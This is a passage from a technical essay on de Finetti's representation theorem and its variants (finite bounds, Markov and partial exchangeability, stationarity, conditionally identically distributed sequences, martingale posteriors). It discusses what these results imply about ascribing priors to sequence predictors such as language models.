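For the first ten of a thousand coin tosses, c = 2, k = 10 and n = 1,000, and the first bound is 0.04. Some prior over θ therefore matches the predictor's probability for every event in those ten tosses to within 0.02. For example, if the predictor gives ten heads in a row probability 0.10, the prior gives it between 0.08 and 0.12. The second bound is 0.09, or 0.045 for a single event.

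The prior here is the predictor's distribution for the proportion K/n, so the comparison is again between draws from an urn without and with replacement. The two differ only when drawing with replacement picks the same ball twice. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair picks the same ball with probability 1/n, so a repeat has probability at most k(k − 1)/(2n). The probability of any event therefore differs between the two procedures by at most that amount, and doubling it gives the second bound. With only a few colours, a repeat matters less, because a different ball of the same colour would have given the same observation.

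Neither rate can be improved. For unlimited outcomes, Gavalakis and colleagues explain this with a shuffled pack of n different cards. Cards dealt from the pack never repeat, whereas any mixture of independent draws can produce repeats. For two colours, *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates a lower bound on the distance from Diaconis and Freedman, which grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn. The constants are not tight, however. With 500 red and 500 black balls, the largest difference in probability between ten draws and ten tosses of a fair coin is about 0.0025, an eighth of the upper bound.

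Newer results tighten the bounds by way of relative entropy, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, with the average taken under the first distribution. Suppose that two forecasters each score the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and that the sequence follows the first one's distribution. The relative entropy is then the second forecaster's expected total shortfall. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement*, proved that with the same prior as above it is at most

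(c − 1)k(k − 1)/(2(n − 1)(n − k + 1))

For ten of a thousand tosses, this is about 0.000045 (using natural logarithms). By Pinsker's inequality, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most the square root of half the relative entropy, which is about 0.005 here.

The table gives the largest difference that each bound allows for a single event at the start of a sequence of 1,000 exchangeable tosses. A value of 1 means that the bound does not restrict the difference.

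| Tosses considered | From 2ck/n | From k(k − 1)/n | From the bound of Johnson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |

For large alphabets, k(k − 1)/n is the better bound. With 50,000 possible tokens and ten items out of a thousand, 2ck/n is 1,000, which is useless because the distance never exceeds 2, while k(k − 1)/n is still 0.09. Gavalakis and colleagues proved a relative-entropy bound of k(k − 1)/(2(n − k + 1)), which also does not depend on the number of possible values. They remark that it is odd for such finite bounds to need no conditions on the outcome space when the infinite theorem does.

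*Elementary Symmetric Polynomial Inequalities for Centered Vectors and Matrices* (2026) gives one condition for both small and large alphabets. The first k items are close to a mixture when k is small compared with n/√T, where T is a measure of variety that is at most the smaller of c − 1 and n − 1. OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 Pro produced two of the paper's main proofs.

### Exact mixtures with negative weights

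An exact formula also exists for finite sequences, but its weights can be negative. The probabilities of the n + 1 possible totals determine an exchangeable distribution over n coin tosses. For any n + 1 different values of θ, some set of weights on them reproduces those probabilities, because finding the weights only requires solving n + 1 independent linear equations. The physicist E. T. Jaynes published this representation for two outcomes in 1986, and Kerns and Székely extended it to arbitrary outcome spaces. Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2014) gave a shorter proof in *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors*.

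The weights for the two-ball urn are −1/2 on θ = 0, 2 on θ = 1/2 and −1/2 on θ = 1, which sum to one. Two reds get probability 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 = 0, as do two blacks, and "red then black" gets 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Bayes' rule also works as arithmetic. After a red ball, multiplying each weight by θ and rescaling leaves 2 on θ = 1/2 and −1 on θ = 1, so the forecast for a second red is 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0, which is correct.

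These weights cannot be degrees of belief. On the usual reading, a degree of belief is the price at which someone would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. A person whose price for θ = 1 was −1/2 would pay 1/2 to give away a ticket that can't lose money, and one whose price for θ = 1/2 was 2 would pay 2 for a ticket that returns at most 1. Both lose money whatever θ is. The formula also fails for sequences longer than those it was built for, since it gives three reds the probability 2 × 1/8 − 1/2 = −1/4.

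The weights are also not unique. Janson and colleagues list others for the same urn, including −5/8 on each of 0 and 1 with 9/8 on each of 1/3 and 2/3. All of these sets give the same probabilities for two draws, but for four reds the first set gives −3/8 and this one −7/18. Kerns and Székely nevertheless use signed weights in place of a prior. They show that under the usual conditions the resulting posteriors still concentrate on the true parameter value, so any oddity fades in the limit. This justifies using the weights for calculation, but they would still not express any opinion about θ held by a forecaster who used them.

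### Predictors that see only the last few items

The opposite problem arises when the sequence is infinite but the predictor's memory is finite. After some start-up period, such a predictor of coin tosses uses only the last w tosses, so its forecast for heads is f(u), where u is the sequence of those w outcomes and f is a fixed function. Very few such predictors can be exchangeable over an infinite sequence.

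Suppose an exchangeable predictor's forecast f(u) depends only on u, the window of the last w binary symbols, and let μ be its mixing measure over the bias θ. If θ lies strictly between 0 and 1, then with probability one every possible window recurs infinitely often, and the forecast is f(u) each time u recurs. Fortini and Petrone state that the forecasts of an exchangeable predictor converge to θ, so f(u) must equal θ for all 2ʷ windows. Therefore f takes a single value p, which is the only bias strictly between 0 and 1 to which μ can give weight.

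The cases θ = 1 and θ = 0 remain. If θ = 1, the window always consists of heads and the forecasts converge to 1, so f must be 1 for that window. If μ also gave weight to p, f would also have to be p for that window, which is impossible because p is less than 1. The same reasoning applies to θ = 0 with a window of tails. So μ either puts all its weight on one bias or divides it between 0 and 1. In the first case, the predictor treats the tosses as independent and learns nothing from them. In the second, the predictor assigns probability 1 to all outcomes being the same, and learns from the first toss which outcome it will be. With a larger alphabet, μ can give weight to more than one source only if no two of them have a symbol in common, so that a single item identifies the source.

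The restriction applies to any machine with a fixed number of memory states, not only to predictors that use a window. Under any other prior, the forecast keeps rising with each further head in an unbroken run of heads, or keeps falling with each further tail in an unbroken run of tails. The predictor therefore needs infinitely many different forecasts, but a machine with a fixed number of memory states can produce only finitely many. The machine that runs Laplace's rule with two counters stays exactly exchangeable forever only if its counters can grow without limit.

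### What a limited context leaves of the prior

Suppose a predictor uses a windowed version of Laplace's rule. It gives heads probability (h + 1)/(w + 2), where h is the number of heads in the last w tosses, and uses the ordinary rule until w tosses have occurred. For the first w + 1 tosses it agrees with Laplace's rule, so its forecasts match those from a uniform prior over θ. Exchangeability fails at the next toss. With w = 2, HTT and TTH both have probability 1/12, but the forecast for heads is 1/4 after HTT and 1/2 after TTH, so HTTH has probability 1/48 and TTHH has 1/24.

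In the long run, the windowed rule behaves completely differently from the uniform prior. Any window can eventually lead to any other, and the rule treats heads and tails alike, so its joint distribution gives probability one to a long-run frequency of 1/2. An investigator who studied only sequences of up to w + 1 tosses would find an even spread of opinion about the bias, even though the frequency of heads would settle at 1/2 every time the predictor ran on its own samples for long enough.

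The same is true of a language model with a limited context once the earliest tokens drop out. Unless the model falls under one of the exceptions, its forecasts cannot remain exchangeable forever, so the infinite theorem does not give it a prior. An as-if attribution is therefore limited to a specified sequence length, and it requires evidence that the model's joint distribution over that length is exchangeable and can be extended to an infinite exchangeable sequence. The extension need not match the model's own continuation. For example, Laplace's rule extends the first w + 1 tosses of its windowed version, even though the windowed version's later forecasts differ. Even with such an extension, the distribution over sequences of n tosses determines only the first n moments of the prior.

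The finite bounds apply even without evidence of extendibility. A model that is exactly exchangeable over 1,000 tosses must give the first ten nearly the same probabilities as some prior over θ would. The bounds don't guarantee this for all 1,000 tosses, because the model's probabilities might match those of draws without replacement from an urn that is almost empty by the end.

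## Sequences in which order partly matters

An exchangeable predictor cannot respond to patterns in the order of outcomes. Suppose twenty tosses run HTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHTHT. In *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, Schwarz considers heads more likely on the next toss, since the tosses may well keep alternating. The sequence THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT also has ten heads and ten tails, but after it heads and tails seem about equally likely. An exchangeable predictor must give the same forecast after both sequences, and Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 11/22 = 1/2. Weaker symmetries let the forecasts differ and still yield a prior, though over a different latent parameter.

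### Several coins

De Finetti introduced one such symmetry in 1938, in a note that Fortini and Petrone quote at length. Its simplest example is a person tossing two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, the person may treat all the tosses as a single exchangeable sequence. If the coins have nothing in common, tosses of one give no information about the other. If they look almost alike, tosses of one should still affect the forecast for the other, but less directly.

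In all three cases, the order of the tosses of any one coin does not matter. The tosses are partially exchangeable in de Finetti's sense when reordering the tosses of each coin among themselves leaves the joint probability unchanged. Exchanging a toss of coin A with a toss of coin B may change it. If each coin has an endless supply of tosses, there is exactly one joint distribution μ over the two biases such that h heads in n tosses of A and k heads in m tosses of B, in any specified order, have the probability

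∫ θ_Aʰ(1 − θ_A)ⁿ⁻ʰ × θ_Bᵏ(1 − θ_B)ᵐ⁻ᵏ μ(dθ_A, dθ_B)

Given the two biases, all the tosses are independent, so any information that one coin gives about the other comes from μ. Suppose that each coin has bias 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability, and that the two biases agree with probability 0.8. One head from coin A raises the forecast probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.625 for A and to 0.575 for B. The forecast for B would have risen to 0.625 if the biases were certain to agree, and stayed at 0.5 if they were independent.

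### Counting transitions

*On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences* (Di Cecco, 2009) recounts that de Finetti later suggested classifying each item by the one before it. This treats tosses that follow heads as tosses of one coin and tosses that follow tails as tosses of another. *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) replaces this idea with a condition on counts. A sequence is Markov exchangeable if any two finite sequences have the same probability whenever they start with the same item and contain the same number of transitions from i to j, for every pair of items i and j.

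The sequences 001101 and 011001 both start with 0, and each contains one transition from 0 to 0, two from 0 to 1, one from 1 to 0 and one from 1 to 1. A Markov exchangeable predictor therefore gives them the same probability. Exchangeability would make all twenty sequences with three 0s and three 1s equally probable. Under Markov exchangeability, the probability of these two must match only that of 010011 and 001011, so the predictor can give 000111 a different probability.

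Running two copies of Laplace's rule, one for the tosses that follow heads and one for those that follow tails, gives a predictor of this kind. If the current item is i, it gives j the probability

(tᵢⱼ + 1)/(tᵢ + 2)

where tᵢⱼ is the number of past transitions from i to j and tᵢ is the number of past transitions out of i. Starting from 0, the forecasts along 001101 are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and those along 011001 are 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2. Both products are 1/72.

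This doubled rule handles the alternating tosses better. Both sequences of twenty tosses end in tails and contain nine earlier tails. In the alternating sequence, heads followed all nine, so the forecast for heads is 10/11. In the scrambled sequence, heads followed six of the nine, so the forecast is 7/11.

### The theorem for Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next item depends on the past only through the current item. Its transition matrix is a table whose entry θᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from i to j, so each row sums to one. For coin tosses, the probability of heads after heads and the probability of heads after tails determine the whole table.

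Diaconis and Freedman's theorem applies to Markov exchangeable sequences that are recurrent, meaning that they return to their first item infinitely often with probability one. For such a sequence, starting from a given item, there is a distribution μ over transition matrices such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ ∏ θᵢⱼ^tᵢⱼ μ(dθ)

where the product runs over all pairs i, j. Only one μ does this, if we disregard the rows for items that never occur. The matrix takes the place of the coin's bias, and it is the limit of the observed transition proportions, just as the bias was the limit of the frequency of heads. The prior behind the doubled rule makes the two probabilities independent and each uniform between 0 and 1.

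*Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (Fortini and Petrone, 2014) summarises the proof, which reduces the theorem to de Finetti's. Cutting the sequence just before each return to its first item divides it into blocks, so 001101 becomes 0, 011 and 01. Every completed block starts with 0 and is followed by another 0, so swapping two completed blocks leaves all the transition counts unchanged. Swapping 0 and 011, for example, turns 001101 into 011001. Recurrence guarantees infinitely many blocks, and Markov exchangeability makes them exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, the blocks are then independent and identically distributed, given a latent parameter. A Markov exchangeable sequence with independent and identically distributed blocks is a Markov chain.

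The same article connects the theorem to de Finetti's coins. Each item has a list of successors, which are the items that came straight after its first occurrence, its second, and so on. A sequence is recurrent and Markov exchangeable exactly when these lists are partially exchangeable in de Finetti's sense, with one "coin" per item. The rows of the matrix are independent under the prior exactly when the forecast after an item depends only on what followed that item before. The doubled rule meets this condition, but a predictor that expected tails to follow tails because it had seen heads follow heads nine times in ten would not.

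Di Cecco points out that the two descriptions differ for finite sequences. As with ordinary exchangeability, a finite sequence can also be Markov exchangeable without being a mixture of Markov chains. In *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, Zaman (1986) proved a counterpart of the finite bounds for exchangeable sequences. If a Markov exchangeable sequence of n items is also stationary, so that blocks have the same probability wherever they start, any k consecutive items are nearly a mixture of Markov chains when k is small compared with n.

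### Sequences that never return

De Finetti had suggested a version of the theorem without the recurrence condition, but it is false. *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (Halberstam and Hutchcroft, 2024) gives the counterexample of a predictor that is certain the sequence will be 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, …. No other sequence has the same first item and transition counts as any initial stretch of this one, so the predictor is trivially Markov exchangeable. But a Markov chain's next step does not depend on how many 0s it has already produced. If a chain starts at 0 and repeats 0 with probability r, the probability that it produces exactly two 0s before moving on is r(1 − r), which is at most 1/4. Any mixture of Markov chains therefore also gives this event a probability of at most 1/4, while the predictor gives it probability 1.

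The theorem can fail in the same way even with only two symbols. It fails for the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, … because the chain leaves 0 and never returns.

A latent parameter still exists in these cases. Halberstam and Hutchcroft proved a 1980 conjecture by Diaconis and Freedman about sequences that visit each item only finitely often. They showed that at most one Markov exchangeable distribution is possible for a given first item and given total numbers of transitions of each kind over the whole infinite sequence. A Markov exchangeable predictor of such sequences therefore behaves as if it had a prior over those totals. Like the number of red balls in a finite urn, these totals are only counts of what the sequence contains.

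### Longer memory

Predicting the pattern HHTHHTHHT… with certainty requires remembering the last two items. The last item alone is not enough, because H is followed by H half the time and by T the other half. With two items, HH is always followed by T, while HT and TH are always followed by H. The theorem covers this case if we treat each overlapping pair of items as a single state. For a memory of k items, the symmetry requires that two sequences have equal probability whenever they have the same first k items and the same count of every block of k + 1 items. If the first block of k items recurs infinitely often, θ is a table of next-item probabilities with one row for each possible block of k items.

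Aswadi and colleagues use this scale to organise several experiments on transformers, with ordinary exchangeability as the case k = 0. Each step up the scale weakens the symmetry and enlarges the parameter. For coin tosses, its number of rows doubles at each step. With 50,000 possible tokens, a memory of two tokens requires 2.5 billion rows.

### Inputs and outputs

In regression, each item is a pair of an input x and an output y, such as a drug's dose and its effect. The order of the pairs may not matter, even though it matters which output belongs to which input. If the pairs form an infinite exchangeable sequence, de Finetti's theorem lets us treat them as independent draws from a common distribution F over pairs. F consists of a distribution over inputs and, for each input, a distribution over outputs. In regression, θ is the second component, which is a function of the input. In the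 linear regression task of Aswadi and colleagues, each output is a weighted sum of the input's components plus normal noise, so a prior over the list of weights is a prior over functions.

A regression predictor usually forecasts only the outputs, so its forecasts alone do not define a joint distribution over pairs. Applying the theorem requires adding a distribution for the inputs. The function θ is then defined only for inputs that this distribution can produce, and the theorem gives no prior over its behaviour elsewhere.

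We can also treat each input value as a separate coin. *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (2020) takes this approach to people in subpopulations, where a category such as sex determines who is comparable with whom. The approach works less well for inputs on a continuous scale, such as doses. If no dose ever repeats, there are no outputs at the same dose to reorder, so the symmetry imposes no constraint. De Finetti had noticed that each prediction then concerns a new type of trial, about which all information is indirect. Any learning must come from further assumptions about how outputs at different inputs relate. Fortini and Petrone give the example of success rates that follow a known function of the dose with a few unknown coefficients.

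### The general pattern

Under each of these symmetries, a sequence's probability depends only on a summary of the sequence, called a sufficient statistic, so two sequences with the same summary are equally probable. Diaconis and Freedman developed this general account in *Partial Exchangeability and Sufficiency* (1984).

For sequences of n items, the representation follows directly from the symmetry. Di Cecco states that every distribution with the symmetry is a unique mixture of extreme distributions, each spread evenly over the sequences with one particular value of the summary. The weight on each extreme distribution is the predictor's probability for that value. For example, the distribution of a finite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of the distributions produced by drawing from urns without replacement until they are empty. *de Finetti reductions for partially exchangeable probability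 distributions* (2018) notes that the result holds for any way of sorting finite sequences into classes.

The main task is to find the extreme distributions for infinite sequences. The latent parameter labels these distributions. Lauritzen (1980) observes in *Examples of extreme point models in statistics* that many standard statistical models arise in this way. The table lists the main cases.

| Symmetry | Summary that determines the probability | Latent parameter for infinite sequences |
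|---|---|---|
| Exchangeability | Count of each outcome | Probability of each outcome |
| De Finetti's partial exchangeability | Count of each outcome for each coin | One bias per coin |
| Markov exchangeability, with recurrence | First item and transition counts | Transition matrix |
| The same with a memory of k items | First k items and counts of blocks of k + 1 | Next-item probabilities after each block of k |

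Weaker symmetries are harder to test because they sort the sequences into more and smaller classes. The 1,024 sequences of ten tosses fall into 11 classes under exchangeability and 92 under Markov exchangeability. With three tosses, each sequence has its own Markov class, so every predictor satisfies the condition. With four, the condition requires only that a predictor give 0010 the same probability as 0100, and 1101 the same probability as 1011. Short sequences therefore provide very little evidence of Markov exchangeability.

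### Stationary sequences

Stationarity is the weakest of the familiar symmetries. It requires only that any block of items have the same probability wherever in the sequence it starts. Every infinite exchangeable sequence is stationary, but so are many sequences with patterns. The extreme stationary distributions are the ergodic ones, in which, with probability one, every block's long-run frequency equals its probability. By the ergodic decomposition theorem, as stated in *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (Al-Najjar and Shmaya, 2014), every stationary distribution over a finite alphabet is a unique mixture of ergodic distributions. The latent parameter is in effect the complete list of long-run block frequencies. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* presents de Finetti's theorem as a special case of this decomposition.

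According to *Exchangeable Processes*, a stationary process is exchangeable if and only if its forecasts depend only on the frequencies of past outcomes. The forecaster described earlier, who gives 1/2 twice and then the observed frequency, meets the condition on forecasts, but the resulting process is not stationary. Heads then tails has probability 1/4 on the first two tosses and 1/8 on the second and third.

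A forecaster who knows the ergodic parameter may still need past outcomes to predict the next one. Al-Najjar and Shmaya describe an economy with a hidden state, good or bad, that persists from one period to the next with probability p. Each period's observed outcome matches the hidden state with probability q. Even when p and q are known, the best forecast depends on the entire history, because every past outcome gives some information about the current hidden state. A forecaster of this economy has beliefs about the hidden state as well as about p and q, but only p and q belong to the latent parameter of the decomposition.

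A stationary process has only one representation as a mixture of ergodic processes, but if the components are unrestricted, calling a process a mixture conveys almost nothing about it. For example, tosses of a fair coin are also a mixture of deterministic processes, one for each infinite sequence of heads and tails. The latent parameter is then the entire future, and Bayes' rule narrows the posterior towards the true sequence while the forecast for the next toss stays at 1/2. In *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999) note that every process has infinitely many Bayesian representations. They prove that if the process meets a mixing condition, exactly one of these satisfies two requirements. Its components must be learnable, meaning that forecasts from past data approach those of someone who knows the component, and further observations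 must not improve a component's own forecasts.

The ergodic decomposition satisfies a weaker form of learnability. Al-Najjar and Shmaya prove that the forecasts come close to those of someone who knows the ergodic component, except in a share of periods that shrinks to zero. They also give an example in which the exceptions continue forever.

### Which parameter to ascribe

Laplace's rule is exchangeable, so it is also Markov exchangeable and stationary. Each of the three theorems therefore gives it a prior, and these priors are equivalent. The uniform distribution over θ becomes a prior over transition matrices that covers only those with two equal rows, or a prior over ergodic processes that covers only independent tosses. Using a weaker symmetry than necessary makes the prior more complicated to describe but does not change it.

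Assuming a stronger symmetry than the predictor has can lead an investigator to attribute the wrong beliefs to it. Suppose an investigator runs the doubled rule on its own samples, records the long-run frequency of heads, and treats the results as a prior over a coin's bias. A Markov chain that changes sides 90 per cent of the time and a fair coin both have a long-run frequency of 1/2. The investigator would count both as belief in a fair coin, although after tails the chain implies a forecast of 0.9 for heads and the coin implies 0.5. An as-if attribution therefore has to specify the symmetry as well as the prior.

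The choice also affects which hypotheses can gain support. Schwarz points out that a noninformative prior over Markov chains gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the tosses are independent. The doubled rule's prior spreads the two probabilities of heads evenly over a square, and the tosses are independent only on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Because the diagonal has no area, its probability is zero, and no amount of data can raise it, even though the forecasts get closer and closer to the correct ones when the tosses are independent.

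To take independence seriously, a predictor must give it a separate share of the prior. Suppose a predictor puts 1/2 on Laplace's rule and 1/2 on the doubled rule with an even chance for the first toss. This mixture is still Markov exchangeable, because independent tosses are a special kind of Markov chain. The alternating twenty tosses have probability 1/3,879,876 under Laplace's rule and 1/220 under the doubled rule, so the odds against independence become about 17,600 to 1. The scrambled sequence has probability 1/3,880,800 under the doubled rule, nearly the same as under Laplace's rule, so the odds stay almost even. The forecast for heads is about 0.91 after the alternating sequence and 0.57 after the scrambled one.

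Schwarz's own objection goes further, holding that a reasonable person also gives some credence to fixed patterns, such as heads on every prime-numbered toss, which is not even stationary. The person's overall probabilities then have none of these symmetries. Schwarz suggests that their probabilities conditional on none of a finite list of patterns holding may still have one. The representation theorems would then describe only part of the person's opinion.

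### Text

Text is not exchangeable word by word. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words but describe different events, and a scrambled sentence usually has almost no chance of occurring. A statistical model can still be designed to ignore word order. In the hierarchical Dirichlet process, which Fortini and Petrone describe, each document is an exchangeable sequence of words. A topic is a distribution over the vocabulary, and each document mixes the same topics in its own proportions. Words can therefore be swapped within a document without changing the probability the model assigns, but not generally between documents, just as tosses can be reordered for one coin but not swapped between coins with different biases. The latent parameter describes what a document is about but not its grammar.

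Markov exchangeability over blocks of words would restore local order but would require the enormous tables described above. Stationarity keeps order at every distance. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) argues that a stationary model of language should be nonergodic, because keywords reveal which of several topics a text is about, and different topics correspond to different ergodic components. Since books cover an immense range of topics, the article considers processes in which specifying the topic of an endless text takes infinitely many independent yes-or-no facts. Laplace's rule is a simple example, in which the facts are the binary digits of the coin's bias.

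Real documents are not quite stationary either. They have titles and opening sentences, so a block such as "Once upon a time" is far more probable at the start than in the middle. A language model that has learned this assigns blocks different probabilities at different positions, so the ergodic decomposition can apply to it only approximately, for text well away from the beginning.

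## Predictors that are only approximately exchangeable

Training brings a network's forecasts close to those of an ideal predictor but leaves small errors, which rarely preserve a symmetry exactly. The errors can also build up over a sequence. A predictor that gives heads probability 0.51 on every toss makes a thousand heads in a row about 400 million times as probable as one that gives 0.50. Statisticians have therefore looked for conditions weaker than exchangeability that still yield a latent parameter, at least for the later part of a sequence.

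### A forecast that moves towards each outcome

Consider a predictor of coin tosses whose forecast for heads starts at 1/2. After each toss, the forecast p moves a fraction α of the way towards 1 if the coin landed heads, giving p + α(1 − p), or towards 0 if it landed tails, giving p − αp. The fraction may vary from toss to toss, but all its values must be fixed in advance.

Laplace's rule has this form. After h heads in n tosses, it forecasts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). Moving this forecast a fraction 1/(n + 3) of the way toward the outcome of toss n + 1 gives (h + 2)/(n + 3) after heads and (h + 1)/(n + 3) after tails.

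Now let α be 1/2 at every toss, and call the result the half-step rule. Its forecast is 0.375 after HT and 0.625 after TH, so the order of the tosses matters. HT and TH each have probability 1/8, but HTH has probability 3/64 and THH has 5/64. In binary, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the digits of the forecast after the point are the past tosses in reverse order, followed by a 1. The forecast is 0.011 after HT and 0.101 after TH. Each of the 1,024 histories of ten tosses therefore leads to a different forecast, whereas Laplace's rule has only eleven forecasts after ten tosses.

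Forecasting with a constant fraction is called exponential smoothing. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) suggests it may suit a forecaster who has only vague opinions about how the data depend on one another but thinks older observations should count for less.

### The martingale property

If the present forecast is p, the predictor gives heads probability p, so the average of its next forecast is

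p × (p + α(1 − p)) + (1 − p) × (p − αp) = p

A predictor has the martingale property when its current forecast always equals the average of its future forecasts. The calculation shows that any preset list of fractions gives this property. When there are more than two outcomes, the property must hold for the probability of every event.

Equivalently, a sequence is conditionally identically distributed, or c.i.d., if after any history all future items have the same distribution. After one head, for example, the half-step rule gives heads probability 3/4 on the second toss, and also on the third, because 3/4 × 7/8 + 1/4 × 3/8 = 3/4. The two definitions are equivalent because the next forecast, averaged over the possible values of the next item, equals the present probability for the item after next.

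*Limit theorems for a class of identically distributed random variables* (Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, 2004) introduced the term and developed the theory, starting from results of Olav Kallenberg. Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., since swapping the next item with a later one changes no probability. The converse is false. One of the paper's counterexamples is a Pólya urn in which the number of balls added can change from draw to draw. Adding one ball each time gives Laplace's rule, while adding 2ⁿ balls after the nth draw gives the half-step rule. If the numbers are fixed in advance, the draws are exchangeable only when the same number is added every time.

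### Why the forecasts settle

Forecasts with the martingale property converge with probability one under the predictor's own distribution. To see why, suppose a ticket's price always equals the current forecast for heads. On average the price stays the same from one toss to the next, so no trading strategy has a positive expected profit. A trader who buys whenever the price is below 0.4 and sells once it is above 0.6 gains at least 0.2 on each completed trade and loses at most 0.4 on a last unsold ticket. The expected number of completed trades is therefore at most two. A similar bound applies to any pair of levels, so the forecast cannot swing between them forever.

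Berti and colleagues prove that the observed frequency of heads converges to the same limit, θ, as the forecast. Once the forecast is close to θ, the next few tosses barely change it, so they are nearly independent, each with probability θ of heads. The sequence is then asymptotically exchangeable, meaning that as more of its first tosses are dropped, the distribution of the rest approaches that of an exchangeable sequence whose mixing measure is the distribution of θ.

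The fractions determine which limits are possible. A step with fraction α multiplies the average value of p(1 − p) by 1 − α². Under Laplace's rule the factors are 8/9, 15/16, 24/25 and so on. Their product is 2/3, so the average falls from 1/4 to 1/6, which is the average of θ(1 − θ) under the uniform prior. Under the half-step rule the factor is always 3/4, so the average falls to zero and the limit must be 0 or 1. The forecast cannot settle at 0.6, for example, because the next toss would move it by at least 0.2.

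When the half-step rule runs on its own samples, each run eventually becomes all heads or all tails, with probability 1. The second toss differs from the first with probability 1/4, and the probability of a switch falls by a quarter with each later toss. The expected number of switches in an infinite run is therefore 1/4 + 3/16 + 9/64 + … = 1. About 58 per cent of runs never switch.

### What exchangeability adds

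Kallenberg proved that a c.i.d. sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is stationary. Stationarity is sufficient because a c.i.d. sequence is asymptotically exchangeable, meaning that its distribution approaches an exchangeable one as more of its first items are dropped. Dropping the first items of a stationary sequence does not change its distribution, so the distribution must have been exchangeable from the start.

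The half-step rule is not stationary. It gives two heads in a row probability 12/32 on the first and second tosses, 13/32 on the second and third, and values approaching 1/2 for later pairs. Fortini and Petrone interpret a c.i.d. sequence that is not exchangeable as an assumption that the process evolves over time in a restricted way. Each item on its own has the same distribution, and the process approaches exchangeability.

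Berti and colleagues give another test, by which a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it remains c.i.d. after every rearrangement of finitely many items. The half-step rule fails this test when the tosses are revealed in reverse. Given only that the third toss was heads, the rule's joint distribution assigns heads probability 13/16 on the second toss but 3/4 on the first.

### The martingale posterior

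*Martingale posterior distributions* (Fong, Holmes and Walker, 2023) uses this convergence for inference. It treats uncertainty about θ as uncertainty about the observations still missing. Starting from the observed items, the method repeatedly draws the next item from the predictor's forecast and adds it to the history until the forecast settles. The value it reaches is one sample of θ. Repeating the procedure gives a distribution of limits, which is the martingale posterior. In practice, each simulation stops after a large finite number of items.

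An ordinary posterior requires a prior and a model of the data given θ, whereas the martingale posterior requires only a forecasting rule. If the predictor is exchangeable, the two posteriors agree, by an argument that goes back to Joseph Doob in 1949. For instance, if we use Laplace's rule to simulate further tosses after two heads, the limiting frequency of heads has the density 3θ² found earlier. Battiston and Cappello (2025) note in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* that for other c.i.d. predictors the agreement may hold only asymptotically.

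The half-step rule shows how large the difference can be. After HT, its martingale posterior assigns probability 0.375 to θ = 1 and 0.625 to θ = 0. An ordinary posterior over a coin's bias would assign zero probability to both values, because the head rules out θ = 0 and the tail rules out θ = 1.

The half-step rule still obeys Bayes' rule, because θ is a random quantity in its joint distribution. But θ is the side on which the tosses eventually settle rather than a constant bias, and the tosses are not independent given θ. The sequence HT has probability 3/32 if the tosses will settle on heads and 5/32 if they will settle on tails. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 3/8 that they will settle on heads, which equals the half-step rule's forecast of heads after HT.

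The martingale property makes the mean of the martingale posterior equal to the present forecast. The posterior's width depends on how much the forecasts have been changing. Fortini and Petrone show that, under certain conditions on these changes, the martingale posterior is approximately normal for large n. To estimate its variance, they multiply the mth change in the forecast by m, square it, average over the n changes so far, and divide by n. Under Laplace's rule the mth change is roughly the outcome minus the forecast, divided by m, so after 60 heads in 100 tosses the estimated standard deviation is about 0.05, as in the ordinary posterior. However, a predictor that always forecasts 1/2 has a martingale posterior of zero width, so a narrow one does not always reflect learning.

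The limit also need not match anything outside the simulation. *PFN-TS* (2026), an article on choosing actions under uncertainty, notes that the limit is not necessarily the true value of the quantity being predicted. Suppose the half-step rule receives the tosses of a real fair coin. Since the latest tosses are the leading binary digits of its forecast, the forecast moves evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and never converges. Yet at every step the martingale posterior puts all its weight on 0 and 1.

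### Belief in a two-headed coin

The half-step rule gives HT probability 1/8. A person who believed the coin to be either two-headed or two-tailed would give HT probability zero, because after the first head they would be certain of heads forever. So although the limits suggest that the rule predicts as if it held this belief, its predictions already differ from that person's at the second toss.

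It is more accurate to say the predictor believes that the tosses will eventually all come out the same, although the early ones may be mixed. For later tosses, this belief becomes hard to distinguish from the two-sided prior. By the twenty-first toss, the predictor's initial probability that the next toss will differ is below 0.001.

Even the more accurate attribution fits poorly with the reason for using exponential smoothing. A forecaster who discounts old tosses because the coin may be changing probably expects it to go on changing, but the rule's joint distribution gives probability one to the tosses becoming constant. Such a forecaster would use the rule to predict the next toss without accepting what it implies about the distant future. The martingale posterior depends on those implications, so it can misrepresent the opinion of someone who adopts a rule for its short-term forecasts.

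### When forecasts drift

Many practical predictors do not even satisfy the martingale property. *PFN-TS* reports that the property fails for TabPFN, a transformer that predicts from tabular data. The drift at each step is the average of the next forecast minus the present forecast, and it is always zero under the martingale property. Several results show that forecasts still converge if the drift is small enough.

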